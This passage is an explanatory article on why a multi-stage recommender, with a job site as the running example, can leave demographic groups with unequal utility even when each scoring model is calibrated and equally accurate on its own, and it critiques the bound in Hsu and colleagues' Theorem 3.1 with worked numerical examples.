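# Why a recommender can be unfair at system level even when each of its scoring models is fair on its own

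## How a recommender combines several models, and what it means for one model to be fair

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection to show each user, such as jobs on a job site, posts in a feed or songs in a music app. Fairness research asks whether these systems serve some groups worse than others, such as women worse than men or older users worse than younger ones. Most of that research examines one prediction model at a time, but large platforms run several models together, and users see only the combined result. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *From Models to Systems* that fairness research should look at the whole system. Three of the four authors list LinkedIn as an affiliation, and the paper's running example is a job site.

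### From millions of jobs to one

When a job seeker opens the site, the platform has a fraction of a second to choose from millions of postings. It has data on her work history, her searches and the postings she opened last week. Her covariates, written X, are all the data the platform has about her except her group membership.

In the first step, candidate retrieval, a fast, rough model cuts the millions of postings to a few hundred or a few thousand. It typically does this by turning the seeker and each posting into lists of numbers and keeping the postings whose numbers are closest to the seeker's. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for jobs and people that scans up to 1.3 billion documents and keeps 1,000, of which a heavier model normally examines the top 250. Later steps work only with the postings they receive, so they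 cannot recover one that retrieval drops.

Each scoring model, f_k, then predicts one outcome k for this seeker and this posting. One model estimates the chance that she clicks, and another the chance that she applies. Hsu and colleagues say there are usually ten or fewer outcomes. The models learn from logged behaviour. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that, for LinkedIn's job recommendations, an application counts as a positive example and a skip or a dismissal as a negative one. In practice, a single large network often produces all the predictions, with a separate output for each. Each output still counts as a scoring model in a fairness test, because it predicts its own outcome and makes its own errors.

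Last comes the serving layer, which has to turn several scores per posting into one. The common method is a weighted sum. Posting j, with features Z^j, receives the total

Σ_k α_k f_k(X, Z^j)

and the posting with the highest total goes to the top of the page. The α_k are the serving weights. They express how much the platform thinks an application should count against a click. *LiRank* (2024) reports a linear combination of this kind for LinkedIn's main feed.

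Suppose Job A is a glamorous opening at a famous firm that many people look at but few apply for, and Job B is plainer but fits the job seeker's background.

| | Click score | Application score | Total with weights 1 and 2 | Total with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With the same four numbers from the scoring models, she sees job A if an application counts twice as much as a click, and job B if it counts four times as much.

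Some real systems depart from this picture by multiplying scores instead of adding them, and some by ranking in two rounds. A few have begun to merge the steps. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two rankers at Yandex Music. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a single network that covers retrieval and both rounds of ranking for ByteDance's shopping service. Both papers still treat a chain of separate stages as the normal industrial design.

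### Why everyone gets the same weights

The formula allows α to differ between users, but it is usually the same for everyone, for a practical reason and a legal one.

The practical reason for using one set of weights for everyone is that the data contain no correct values for them. A click model can learn from past clicks, but no log records how much a click should count relative to an application, so platforms find the weights by trial and error. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe this process at Pinterest. Analysts pick candidate settings offline and test them on live traffic, and decision makers then choose between settings that improve some metrics and worsen others. This often takes weeks to months, and the team considers it intractable to repeat by hand for every kind of user and situation.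 A single set of weights is also easy to inspect, and engineers can change it without retraining any model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, list much the same advantages in *UMRE* and add that fixed weights miss what individual users prefer. Neither team defends shared weights as good for users, and both built systems that set the weights from a user's history and context, so a determined platform can overcome the practical obstacle.

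The legal cause concerns a different kind of personalisation, in which the platform sorts users by demographic group and gives each group its own weights. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) explains the two forms of discrimination that US employment law recognises. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, whether a decision rests openly on a protected characteristic such as sex or race or deliberately uses a stand-in for one, as literacy tests for voters did. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group without justification. Giving each group its own weights looks like disparate treatment, whereas shared weights that happen to serve one group badly could at most be disparate impact.

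Hsu and colleagues say that platforms commonly use one global set of weights because of concerns about disparate treatment. They offer little argument for this concern, and the law is less settled than the practice suggests. Lipton and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, a legal concept, from treatment parity, a technical property that a rule has if it does not take group membership as an input. A rule with treatment parity can still be legally suspect, because it may reconstruct a person's group from other data. Lipton and colleagues also note that there is debate about whether a rule without treatment parity is always unlawful.

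Platforms tend to be careful about using demographic data anyway. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's policy, which is to look for the cause of a disparity, then try remedies that need no demographic data, and use such data in a correction only as a last resort. Banks (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, documents a recent federal retreat from disparate impact that includes an executive order of April 2025, a Justice Department rule of December 2025 and government legal opinions of June 2026. The retreat gives platforms little reason to be less careful, because it eases the pressure on a platform whose shared weights serve one group badly but does not make group-specific weights safer.

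### Testing one model at a time

An auditor can check whether the click model is fair by testing it on its own and comparing its performance across groups. If the model passes, it has per-model fairness. The result depends on which measure the auditor uses, and two matter most here.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks items. It is the share of all pairs of one posting a user clicked and one she ignored in which the model scored the clicked posting higher. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

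Suppose women clicked two postings that the model scored 0.8 and 0.4, and ignored three that it scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each clicked posting with each ignored one gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong, because it scored a clicked posting 0.4 and an ignored one 0.6. Its AUC for women is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose men clicked postings scored 0.4 and 0.2, and ignored ones scored 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The model again ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is the same for both groups and it passes the fairness test.

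With real data, the AUCs for different groups rarely match exactly, but they can come close. In Hsu and colleagues' artificial dataset, the AUC for the first outcome is 0.996 in the larger group and 0.995 in the smaller. On a live site, the figures are lower and vary by outcome. A LinkedIn model that Borisyuk and colleagues use to train their job-search ranker has an AUC, across all users, of 0.804 for applications and 0.677 for clicks. A fairness audit would calculate each of those figures separately for every group.

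In the invented example, every score for men is exactly half the corresponding score for women. AUC does not detect this, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged. Men may click half as often, or the model may underrate them. Calibration distinguishes these cases by testing whether, among items given a score of 0.3, the outcome happens 30% of the time.

To check calibration within groups, the auditor collects 1,000 postings that the application model scored 0.3 for women and 1,000 that it scored 0.3 for men. If 300 in each set led to an application, the model passes at that score, and the auditor checks the next one. If the counts are 300 for women and 200 for men, the model overstates men's likelihood of applying by half. In a system that ranks postings by a weighted sum of scores, this error has the same effect as raising the application weight by half for men only. Raw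 scores from trained models are often miscalibrated, so LinkedIn's search system calibrates them in a separate step before using them.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. If men apply to 30% of the postings they see, a model that gives every posting a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for them, but its AUC is 0.5 because its scores don't separate good postings from bad ones. Joint calibration is a stricter requirement, under which each score must stay correct on average even after all the other scores are known.

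### Fair to whom, and in what currency

On a job site, the same person can be both a viewer and an item. A job seeker is a viewer when she scrolls through postings and an item when she appears in a recruiter's search results. Viewer-side fairness concerns how well the system serves the people who receive recommendations. Item-side fairness concerns how it treats the people or things it recommends. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) gives the example of two applicants with similar qualifications who end up far apart in a recruiter's list.

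LinkedIn applies different fairness tests to the people its system ranks and to the viewers who see the rankings. For the people ranked, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues ask for predictive parity, which is closely related to calibration and requires that the outcome be equally frequent in every group at any given score. For viewers, they compare measures of model and product performance in each group with a minimum standard, which a platform can meet even if one group gets better service than another. They acknowledge that equal treatment by the model does not guarantee equitable outcomes, which they leave to the design of the wider product. Brian Hsu, a co-author of that framework, was later first author of *From Models to Systems*, which focuses on viewers and examines what they actually get.

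A user's utility is the expected outcomes of the item shown, weighted by the user's true preferences. These preferences, written α*(g) for members of group g, are how much those users actually value each outcome, regardless of the weights the platform has chosen. If a job seeker values an application four times as much as a click, and the scores in the table are accurate, job A gives her a utility of 0.50 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.70. The utility gap is the difference between two groups' average utilities.

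Predicted clicks or applications can be used to estimate a user's utility, but they are not the same as utility. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), a study with the French public employment service, starts from the observation that people apply whenever applying seems worth the trouble. An application therefore shows that the expected gain was positive, but doesn't show how large it was. That depends on how much the seeker would like the job and on her chance of getting it. In the study's second randomised experiment, a ranking designed to approximate the expected gain and a ranking based on predicted applications both clearly beat the service's existing methods. The first was only modestly better than the second by the paper's measure of welfare.

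Hsu and colleagues deliberately favor the platform by defining utility only in terms of outcomes it already tracks. This definition leaves out whatever the site cannot log, such as whether a job seeker agrees with an employer's mission. If a gap appears even under this definition, nobody can blame it on the platform having tracked the wrong outcomes.

When Hsu and colleagues write about individual model fairness, "individually fair" means that each model passes its test when taken alone. Elsewhere, "individual fairness" usually concerns people. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, give its best-known form, the rule that similar individuals should be treated similarly, and a looser use for any fairness measured person by person. Fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness between individual people. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025),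 in *Stairway to Fairness*, measured the quality of film recommendations with the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality. For one language model they found 0.13 between groups of users and 0.71 across single users, because quality varied so much within each group. Per-model fairness has little to do with the rule about similar people. A site with shared weights even follows that rule exactly in one respect, since two seekers with the same covariates, facing the same postings, see the same job.

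Suppose the click model and the application model both rank postings equally well for women and for men, and both are calibrated in each group. The serving layer adds their scores using the same weights for everyone. Do women and men get equal utility from the job at the top of the page?

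## Theory: why users with identical covariates can get unequal utility

Users with identical covariates can get unequal utility. If women and men value clicks and applications differently, the same job is worth different amounts to them, and better predictions of clicks and applications do not change that. Hsu and colleagues model this with a small mathematical model. An exact formula for the utility gap between users with the same covariates follows from their definitions in two lines. Their own result, Theorem 3.1, is a looser inequality, and it is easy to read too much into it.

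### What the platform maximises and what the user gets

The site shows a job seeker the retrieved posting with the highest total, Σ_k α_k f_k(X, Z^j). What she gets from it depends on what happens next. Let Y_k be 1 if outcome k follows (she clicks, say) and 0 if it does not. For a member of group g with covariates X, utility is

U_g(X) = E[ Σ_k α*_k(g) · Y_k | X ]

where Y_k refers to the posting shown, and E[ · | X ] is an average over users with covariates X. The two formulas look alike, but the platform chooses the posting with its own weights and its predictions, whereas utility depends on the group's true preferences and on what actually happens.

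The model makes two assumptions. First, retrieval, scoring and serving do not use group membership, so a woman and a man who have the same X and visit at the same moment see the same posting. Second, X contains enough information that outcomes do not depend on group among people with the same X, so the woman and the man are equally likely to click on that posting and equally likely to apply.

Two people can apply equally often even if they value an application very differently because, as the French employment-service study pointed out, applications do not reveal how much people expect to gain. But the assumption of equal application rates is in tension with the paper's own motivation, that demographic groups "may not respond identically to the same job posting" despite similar backgrounds. If responding means clicking or applying, the model does not allow for this difference.

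The model also covers only a single visit and a single posting. Hsu and colleagues call this a major limitation, because one bad visit can drive a user away. The model also assumes that users are well served to the extent that they get what they prefer. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise the use of that idea to justify recommender systems in general. Their objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it does bear on whether a utility gap measures anything that matters to users beyond their preferences.

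### Comparing like with like

The average utility gap between two groups combines several effects. Men on a job site may do better because more of them work in trades for which the site has good postings. They may also do better than women with exactly the same work history. Hsu and colleagues want to isolate the gap between users with the same history, in what they call the "apples-to-apples" comparison.

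To isolate it, they average over an artificial population in which both groups have the same covariates. This "shared" distribution, S_X, gives each possible value x a weight proportional to

p_1(x) · p_0(x) / (p_1(x) + p_0(x))

where p_1(x) is the share of group 1 with covariates x, and p_0(x) the share of group 0. The weight is large where x is common in both groups, and zero where one of them has nobody. If E_1, E_0 and E_S are averages over group 1, group 0 and the shared distribution, the gap splits into three terms:

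E_1[U_1] − E_0[U_0] = (E_1[U_1] − E_S[U_1]) + E_S[U_1 − U_0] + (E_S[U_0] − E_0[U_0])

The equation holds because E_S[U_1] and E_S[U_0] cancel out. A hypothetical site with two kinds of job seeker illustrates the equation's terms.

| | Share of men | Share of women | Men's utility | Women's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | 75% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Nurses | 25% | 75% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

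Men average 0.55 and women 0.35, a gap of 0.20. Under the shared distribution, which weights construction workers and nurses equally, men average 0.50 and women 0.40. The three terms are therefore 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The first and third terms, which make up half the gap, arise because the site serves construction workers better than nurses and a larger share of men than women are construction workers. The middle term, the other half, is the average difference between men and women in the same occupation.

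The split comes from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which uses it to explain why a prediction model does worse in a new place. In one example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The middle term accounted for about 6.3 points of the drop, which means that people with the same recorded characteristics had different employment outcomes in the two states. Hsu and colleagues, who include Namkoong, keep the arithmetic but use the middle term to measure something else. The job-site model assumes there is no difference in outcomes among people with the same X, so the term measures a difference in their preferences.

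Labour economists had a similar idea earlier. Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, split the gender wage gap into four parts and computed two of them only over characteristics that occur among both men and women.

The size of the middle term depends partly on how one defines the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues list other reasonable choices, such as weighting each x by the smaller of the two groups' shares. If 90% of men and 50% of women were construction workers, their formula would give construction workers 79% of the weight, and this alternative would give them 83%. The choice made little qualitative difference in their applications. They also warn that the division between the two outer terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

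Two other difficulties are more serious on a job site. The middle term is an average, so a gap of 0.10 in men's favour among construction workers and one of 0.10 in women's favour among nurses would cancel out to zero. The method also needs some men and women to share the same covariates, because otherwise the shared distribution does not exist. Hsu and colleagues need X to be so detailed that group membership adds nothing to the prediction of outcomes. But the more detail a platform has about people's careers and searches, the easier it becomes to guess their sex from it, and the fewer men and women it can compare.

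### The exact gap between two users with the same X

Take a member of each group with the same X. They see the same posting, and by assumption they are equally likely to click on it and equally likely to apply. Let q_k be the chance that outcome k follows, which is E[Y_k | X] for the posting shown. The first user's utility is Σ_k α*_k(1) · q_k, and the second user's is Σ_k α*_k(0) · q_k. Subtracting gives

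U_1(X) − U_0(X) = Σ_k (α*_k(1) − α*_k(0)) · q_k

This identity is exact, and averaging it over the shared distribution gives the middle term of the split. The scores f_k and the serving weights α_k do not appear on the right-hand side and affect the gap only by determining which posting wins.

If the two groups have the same preferences, the utility gap at X is therefore zero, however bad the models are. With a bad click model, the recommender may show both users a poor job posting, but they get the same utility from it. If preferences differ, improving a model can change the gap only by changing which posting the users see, and the new gap may be larger or smaller.

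The identity also separates the middle term from the accuracy differences that a per-model audit measures. Under the model's assumptions, a scoring model cannot be less accurate for women than for men with the same X, because both the scores and the chances of each outcome are identical for them. Any difference in accuracy between all women and all men must therefore come from their different mixes of covariates. For example, if the application model ranks jobs poorly for nurses, women lose more than men because more of them are nurses, and this loss appears in the outer terms of the split. Repairing the model for nurses is worth doing, but it addresses those outer terms rather than the middle one.

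### Two jobs and two groups

Suppose the site can show either of two postings to users with the same covariates X, and both scoring models give the true probabilities. Users in group 1 are mostly looking around, and they value a click at 0.8 and an application at 0.2. Group 0 values a click at 0.2 and an application at 0.8 because its members need a job soon. The platform uses group 1's preferences as its serving weights for everyone.

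| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Job B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The site shows job A to both groups. A member of group 1 gets a utility of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, and a member of group 0 gets 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The gap is 0.30. The identity gives the same figure, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for clicks minus 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for applications.

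Testing each model separately would reveal no unfairness here. Each model is perfectly calibrated in both groups and has the same AUC for both, because the groups have the same scores and outcome probabilities. This example therefore shows that, even with only two postings, women and men can get unequal utility when each model is fair on its own.

Making one of the models less accurate can remove the gap. Suppose the click model underrates job A and scores it 0.2 instead of 0.6. Job A's total falls to 0.18, so the system recommends job B, whose total is 0.30, and both groups get a utility of 0.30. Group 0 gains 0.10 and group 1 loses 0.20. This is not a sensible remedy, but it shows that accuracy and equality between users with the same X are separate properties.

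Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, reach a related result in a different way. Their platform learns each item's value from users' ratings, but it must choose what to show without any information about the visitor. They prove that if the items with the highest average value across the population are not the best ones for some group, this platform loses welfare on every visit compared with one that knows the visitor's groups, and the loss does not shrink as the platform learns. In the simplest case that their proof covers, two thirds of users value only one item and the remaining third value only another. A platform that can show only one item does best on average by always showing the majority's favourite. It then achieves two thirds of the possible welfare, and the minority gets none.

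The users whom Ling and Ziani's platform cannot tell apart are in the same position as a man and a woman with the same X. In the two-job example, which has the same structure, job A gives the higher average utility whenever group 1 makes up more than a third of users, so a platform that tunes its weights for the average user can choose job A even when group 1 is a minority. But Ling and Ziani measure the total welfare the platform forgoes, which can be large even when the platform serves two groups equally badly. Their theorem therefore supports the general point about ignoring group differences but does not give the size of the gap between groups.

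The 0.30 in the example also depends on the convention that each group's preferences add up to 1, which puts the two groups on a common scale. Suppose that members of group 0 care three times as much about everything, so that their preferences are 0.6 and 2.4. Job A now gives them a utility of 0.60, more than group 1's 0.50, so the gap has changed direction. They still prefer job B to job A by the same ratio, so no one could detect the difference from how they rank the jobs. Anyone who reports a utility gap between groups has to decide how to compare their scales, and that decision can change the gap's size and even its sign.

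### If similar men and women behave differently

The identity requires that men and women with the same X are equally likely to click and to apply. Danish data give some reason to doubt this. Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Gender Application Gap*, studied job applications that recipients of unemployment insurance had to register with the authorities to keep their benefits. The register includes applications from any source and, by the study's estimate, covers 69% to 80% of the jobs these people applied for. Among men and women with similar labour-market records, women applied to jobs whose typical wage was 4.5% lower. Women also sent more of their applications to part-time jobs, jobs with a shorter commute and family-friendly firms.

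The comparison with a job site is imperfect. A platform has data that the Danish register lacks, such as which postings a seeker opened last week, and these may reveal much of what she wants. The register also records where people applied, which depends on the jobs they came across as well as on how they responded to them. Even so, the differences remained after the study controlled for a very rich set of individual characteristics. A platform that relied on work history alone could not safely make the assumption.

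Fluchtmann and colleagues considered several explanations, including differences in confidence and accurate beliefs about discrimination. Their data supported only one, that women and men value aspects of a job other than pay differently, though they could not rule out the others. Hsu and colleagues' argument also depends on preferences differing between groups, but in their model preferences are weights on outcomes such as clicks and applications. A preference for jobs with short commutes would appear in that model as a higher chance of applying to a nearby job. The Danish findings are therefore closer to the kind of difference the model excludes than to the kind it describes.

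If behaviour does differ, the formula needs another term. Let q_k(1) and q_k(0) be the chances of outcome k in the two groups. Then

U_1(X) − U_0(X) = Σ_k (α*_k(1) − α*_k(0)) · q_k(0) + Σ_k α*_k(1) · (q_k(1) − q_k(0))

The first sum is the old gap, and the second is the part due to behaviour. Suppose members of group 0 apply for job A 5% of the time instead of 10%. Their utility falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The gap grows to 0.34, of which 0.33 comes from the first sum and 0.01 from the second.

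An auditor could detect a difference in behaviour between the groups. The application model does not use the user's group, so it has to give one score to people whose true chances are 5% and 10%. A score of 7.5% would be too high for group 0 and too low for group 1. Given enough users, a calibration test by group can detect this error, although no group-blind model can correct it among people with the same X. Hsu and colleagues assume that behaviour is the same, so they consider only the case in which such a test would detect no error.

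### From the identity to Theorem 3.1

Theorem 3.1 is an upper bound on the middle term of the split. The derivation is short. For each outcome, let d_k = α*_k(1) − α*_k(0) be the difference in preferences between the groups, and let f_k be the score of the posting shown. Before averaging over outcomes, the gap at X is

E[ Σ_k d_k · Y_k | X ]

The next step brings in the model's score by writing each outcome as Y_k = (Y_k − f_k) + f_k. The gap then has a part due to prediction error and a part that uses the scores:

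E[ Σ_k d_k · (Y_k − f_k) | X ] + Σ_k d_k · f_k

To bring in the serving weights, Hsu and colleagues add and subtract α_k, so that d_k = (α*_k(1) − α_k) + (α_k − α*_k(0)). Up to this point every line is an exact equation. They then replace each difference with its absolute value, which can only make the sum larger, and average over the shared distribution. The middle term is therefore at most

E_S[ Σ_k ( |d_k| · |Y_k − f_k| + |α_k − α*_k(0)| · f_k + |α_k − α*_k(1)| · f_k ) ]

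This sum has three error terms. One is model error multiplied by the difference in preferences. The other two are the distance between the serving weights and group 0's preferences and the distance between the serving weights and group 1's preferences, each multiplied by the scores.

Hsu and colleagues draw two lessons from the bound. The first is that fair individual models are crucial, because they reduce the model-error term and because differences in preference amplify any model error. The second is that serving weights that do not match users' preferences cause a separate disparity, which most fairness research has ignored. Both lessons treat the three terms as if they were sources of the gap.

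### Testing the bound

In the two-job example, the serving weights equal group 1's preferences, so the distance from group 1 is zero. The distance from group 0 contributes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The model-error term is about 0.40 even though both models are exact, because a score is a probability and an outcome either happens or does not. If a click has a probability of 0.6 and the model scores it 0.6, the error is 0.4 when the click happens (60% of the time) and 0.6 when it does not (40% of the time). The average absolute error is therefore 0.48. For an outcome with probability p, it is 2p(1 − p), which is zero only if the outcome is certain or impossible. For applications to job A, it is 0.18. Multiplying the sum of the two errors, 0.48 and 0.18, by the preference difference of 0.6 gives 0.396.

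The whole bound is therefore about 0.82, while the true gap is 0.30. A loose upper bound could still be a useful guide if it rose and fell with the gap. The table below shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the example.

| Change to the example | Job shown | True gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Both serving weights are doubled | A | 0.30 | 1.78 |
| The application model wrongly scores job A at 0 | A | 0.30 | 0.71 |
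| The click model wrongly scores job A at 0.2 | B | 0 | 0.86 |
| Group 1 has the same preferences as group 0 | A | 0 | 0.84 |

Doubling both weights doubles every posting's total, so it doesn't change what anyone sees, but the bound more than doubles. Hsu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2.3 that only the ratio between the weights matters for choosing the best item.

Making the application model less accurate makes the bound smaller, because absolute error is lower for rounded scores than for correct probabilities. If an outcome happens 10% of the time, a score of 0 has an average absolute error of 0.10, while the correct score of 0.1 has one of 0.18. An engineer who minimised the model-error term would therefore replace calibrated probabilities with zeros and ones. The error in the click model makes the bound larger, even though it closes the gap completely.

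In the last row, both groups value clicks at 0.2 and applications at 0.8, but the platform still uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Everyone gets a utility of 0.20, so there is no gap. However, the bound counts the distance between the platform's weights and the groups' weights twice and comes to 0.84, higher than in the original example, where the gap was 0.30. Here the weight terms measure how poorly the platform's weights fit its users, not inequality between them.

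The weight terms are also of little help in choosing weights. Suppose the platform moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, closer to group 0. Job A is still served, with a total of 0.40 against 0.30. The distance term for group 0 falls from 0.42 to 0.28, and the one for group 1 rises from zero to 0.14, so the sum is still 0.42. Any compromise between the two groups' preferences gives the same sum as long as the served posting stays the same, because for each outcome the distances to the two groups add up to the distance between the groups.

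All of this comes from two steps in the derivation. First, Hsu and colleagues add and subtract α_k. Any number would work in its place because it cancels, and it affects the result only once they take absolute values. Second, taking absolute values discards the signs of the preference differences. In the example, group 1's stronger interest in clicks adds 0.36 to the gap, and its weaker interest in applications subtracts 0.06. The true gap is therefore 0.30, but dropping the signs gives 0.42.

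Theorem 3.1 is nevertheless correct, and it gives an upper bound on the middle term. It also guarantees equal utility in one case, when both groups have the same preferences and the platform uses exactly those preferences as its weights. But an upper bound cannot prove that a gap exists. Hsu and colleagues introduce the theorem as part of showing that gaps can occur even if the individual models are fair. That claim is true, but the identity and an example such as the one above are what prove it. The theorem also does not establish that reducing one of its terms will reduce the gap, and the table contains counterexamples.

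### The part that per-model work can reduce

Of the three terms, only model error is within reach of people who work on one scoring model at a time. In its published form even perfect work cannot bring it to zero, but this is easy to repair. Instead of averaging the absolute errors, one can average the errors first and then take the absolute value. For each outcome the model-error term becomes

|d_k| · |E[Y_k | X] − f_k|

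The bound still holds because its derivation depends only on the average error. An exact model now has no error, and the bound in the example falls from 0.82 to 0.42.

Calibration work already targets this signed error. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Meta uses on hundreds of production models. The tool looks for groups of users, and ranges of scores within those groups, where a model's predictions are too high or too low on average, and then corrects them. Engineers choose the features, such as age or country, but do not have to list the groups in advance. Under the paper's formal definition, predictions that are too high and too low can offset each other within a group. On one of Meta's internal platforms, the tool improved a standard measure of calibration error for 86% of more than 120 models.

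Such corrections do not ensure accurate scores at each value of X. A model can be right on average for the nurses it scores at 0.3 and still score some of them too high and others too low. Tax and colleagues reduce this problem by checking a very large number of overlapping groups. Such corrections also conflict with the rule that platforms should not use group membership. If age defines the groups, a tool that corrects scores by age gives different scores to otherwise identical users, and the assumption that they see the same posting no longer holds.

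Smaller model error makes a platform's estimate of the gap at X more accurate. In the line of the derivation just before the serving weights come in, the gap equals Σ_k d_k · f_k plus the average prediction error multiplied by the preference differences. A platform that knew both groups' preferences could calculate Σ_k d_k · f_k from its own scores, without waiting to see what users do. With exact models, this calculation gives the true gap of 0.30, but if the application model wrongly scores job A at 0, it gives 0.36. Better calibration corrects the estimate, but the gap stays the same unless the site shows a different job.

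## Theory: what a change of weights can and cannot repair

A platform can change its serving weights without retraining any model, so they are an obvious place to start repairing a utility gap. The two-job example shows how much changing them can achieve. Job A attracts more clicks and job B more applications, while group 1 cares mostly about clicks and group 0 mostly about applications. Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of users.

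Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so let them add up to 1 and call the click weight w. Job A's total is then 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.5w. Job B's total is 0.3 whatever w is. The site therefore shows job A if w is above 0.4 and job B if it is below.

| Serving weights | Group 1 sees | Group 0 sees | Utility of group 1 | Utility of group 0 | Average over all users | Gap |
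|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, click weight above 0.4 | A | A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Shared, click weight below 0.4 | B | B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Each group's own preferences | A | B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Group 1's own preferences, with a click weight of 0.8, fall in the first row. Averaging the preferences of all users gives a click weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which falls in the same row, so group 0 gets exactly what it would get if the platform ignored it. With accurate models, a posting's total under the average preferences equals its average utility, so a platform using these weights always picks the posting that is best on average, which here is job A.

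The two groups are equal in the second row, but two thirds of the change comes from making group 1 worse off. An automated search over shared weights, such as the Bayesian optimisation that Hsu and colleagues propose, can only choose between the first two rows. The third row has the highest average and leaves nobody worse off than in the first, but still has a gap of 0.20.

### The gap and the shortfall

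In the third row, each group sees the job that is worth more to its members, so no choice of weights could serve either group better. A gap remains because group 1's best job is worth 0.50 to its members and group 0's is worth 0.30.

A group's shortfall is the utility it loses because it is not shown the best available item for it. If V_g is the utility of that best item for group g, and S_g is the group's shortfall, then the group's utility is V_g − S_g and the gap is

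U_1 − U_0 = (V_1 − V_0) + (S_0 − S_1)

In the example, V_1 − V_0 is always 0.20. When everyone sees job A, group 0 has a shortfall of 0.10, so the gap is 0.30. When everyone sees job B, the gap is zero because group 1 is served so badly that its shortfall of 0.20 cancels its advantage.

Changing the weights can change only the shortfalls, not the difference V_1 − V_0, which depends on which postings the site has. Suppose an employer adds job C, with a 10% chance of a click and a 60% chance of an application. It is worth 0.50 to group 0, as much as job A is worth to group 1, so a site that used each group's own preferences would now have no gap. With the shared click weight of 0.68, however, job C's total is only 0.26, and everyone still sees job A. The gap stays at 0.30, while group 0's shortfall rises from 0.10 to 0.30. An auditor who tracked only the gap would miss that the site now has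 a much better job for group 0 and does not show it.

### Comparing utility between people

Tripling group 0's preference numbers reversed the gap. Even doubling them, from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 1.6, changes which weights look fairest.

| Jobs shown | Gap with the original numbers | Gap with group 0's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B to everyone | 0 | −0.30 |
| A to group 1, B to group 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

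Of the three options, showing job B to everyone gives the smallest gap with the original numbers but the largest with the doubled numbers.

The preference numbers describe the trade-offs each person makes. For a member of group 0, an application is worth four clicks, and doubling both of her preference numbers does not change that. Saying that she gets less than a member of group 1 also requires an exchange rate between the two people. Making each person's preferences add up to 1 sets this rate by assuming that one click plus one application matters equally to everyone, but someone who has to find work this month may have more at stake in both. Maximising the average requires an exchange rate too. If everything mattered more than eight times as much to group 0 as the original numbers imply, job B would have the higher average even with group 0 at 20% of users.

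Hsu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They reject the average gap as a target partly because it depends on scale, and use Deviation from Equal Representation (DER) instead. DER is calculated from each group's share of the sum of the groups' average utilities, and equals 1 when the shares are equal. Doubling everyone's utility leaves DER unchanged, but when everyone sees job A, doubling only group 0's utility raises it from 0.82 to 0.99. A measure based on shares therefore requires what Nebel (2024) calls an interpersonal ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one person has twice as much welfare as another. Nebel considers this the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. A platform can avoid this requirement by applying DER to a count, such as hires per user, but DER then measures how evenly hires are spread, not what a hire is worth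 to each person.

Shortfalls are less sensitive to rescaling. Doubling group 0's utilities doubles its shortfall under job A from 0.10 to 0.20, but the group still gets two thirds of what its best job would give. Rescaling cannot remove a shortfall, because whether a group has one depends only on how its own members compare the jobs. Choosing between two shortfalls still requires a judgement about people. Group 0 loses a third of its best utility if everyone is shown job A, and group 1 loses two fifths of its own if everyone is shown job B.

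### Personalising the weights on what the platform knows

Like Pinterest and Kuaishou, the Chinese shopping site Taobao already varies weights between users. Its system calculates them from a shopper's profile, past purchases and current search. No such system can distinguish between two users with the same X. They get the same weights and the same scores, so they see the same posting, and the formula for the gap between them still holds.

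Personalising on X can still help a group as a whole if X is related to group membership. Suppose the site has 100 users, 80 of them in group 1, and has data on each user's trade. Suppose also, for simplicity, that clicks and applications are equally likely in both trades.

| | Members of group 1 | Members of group 0 | Average click weight | Job shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | 76 | 8 | 0.74 | A |
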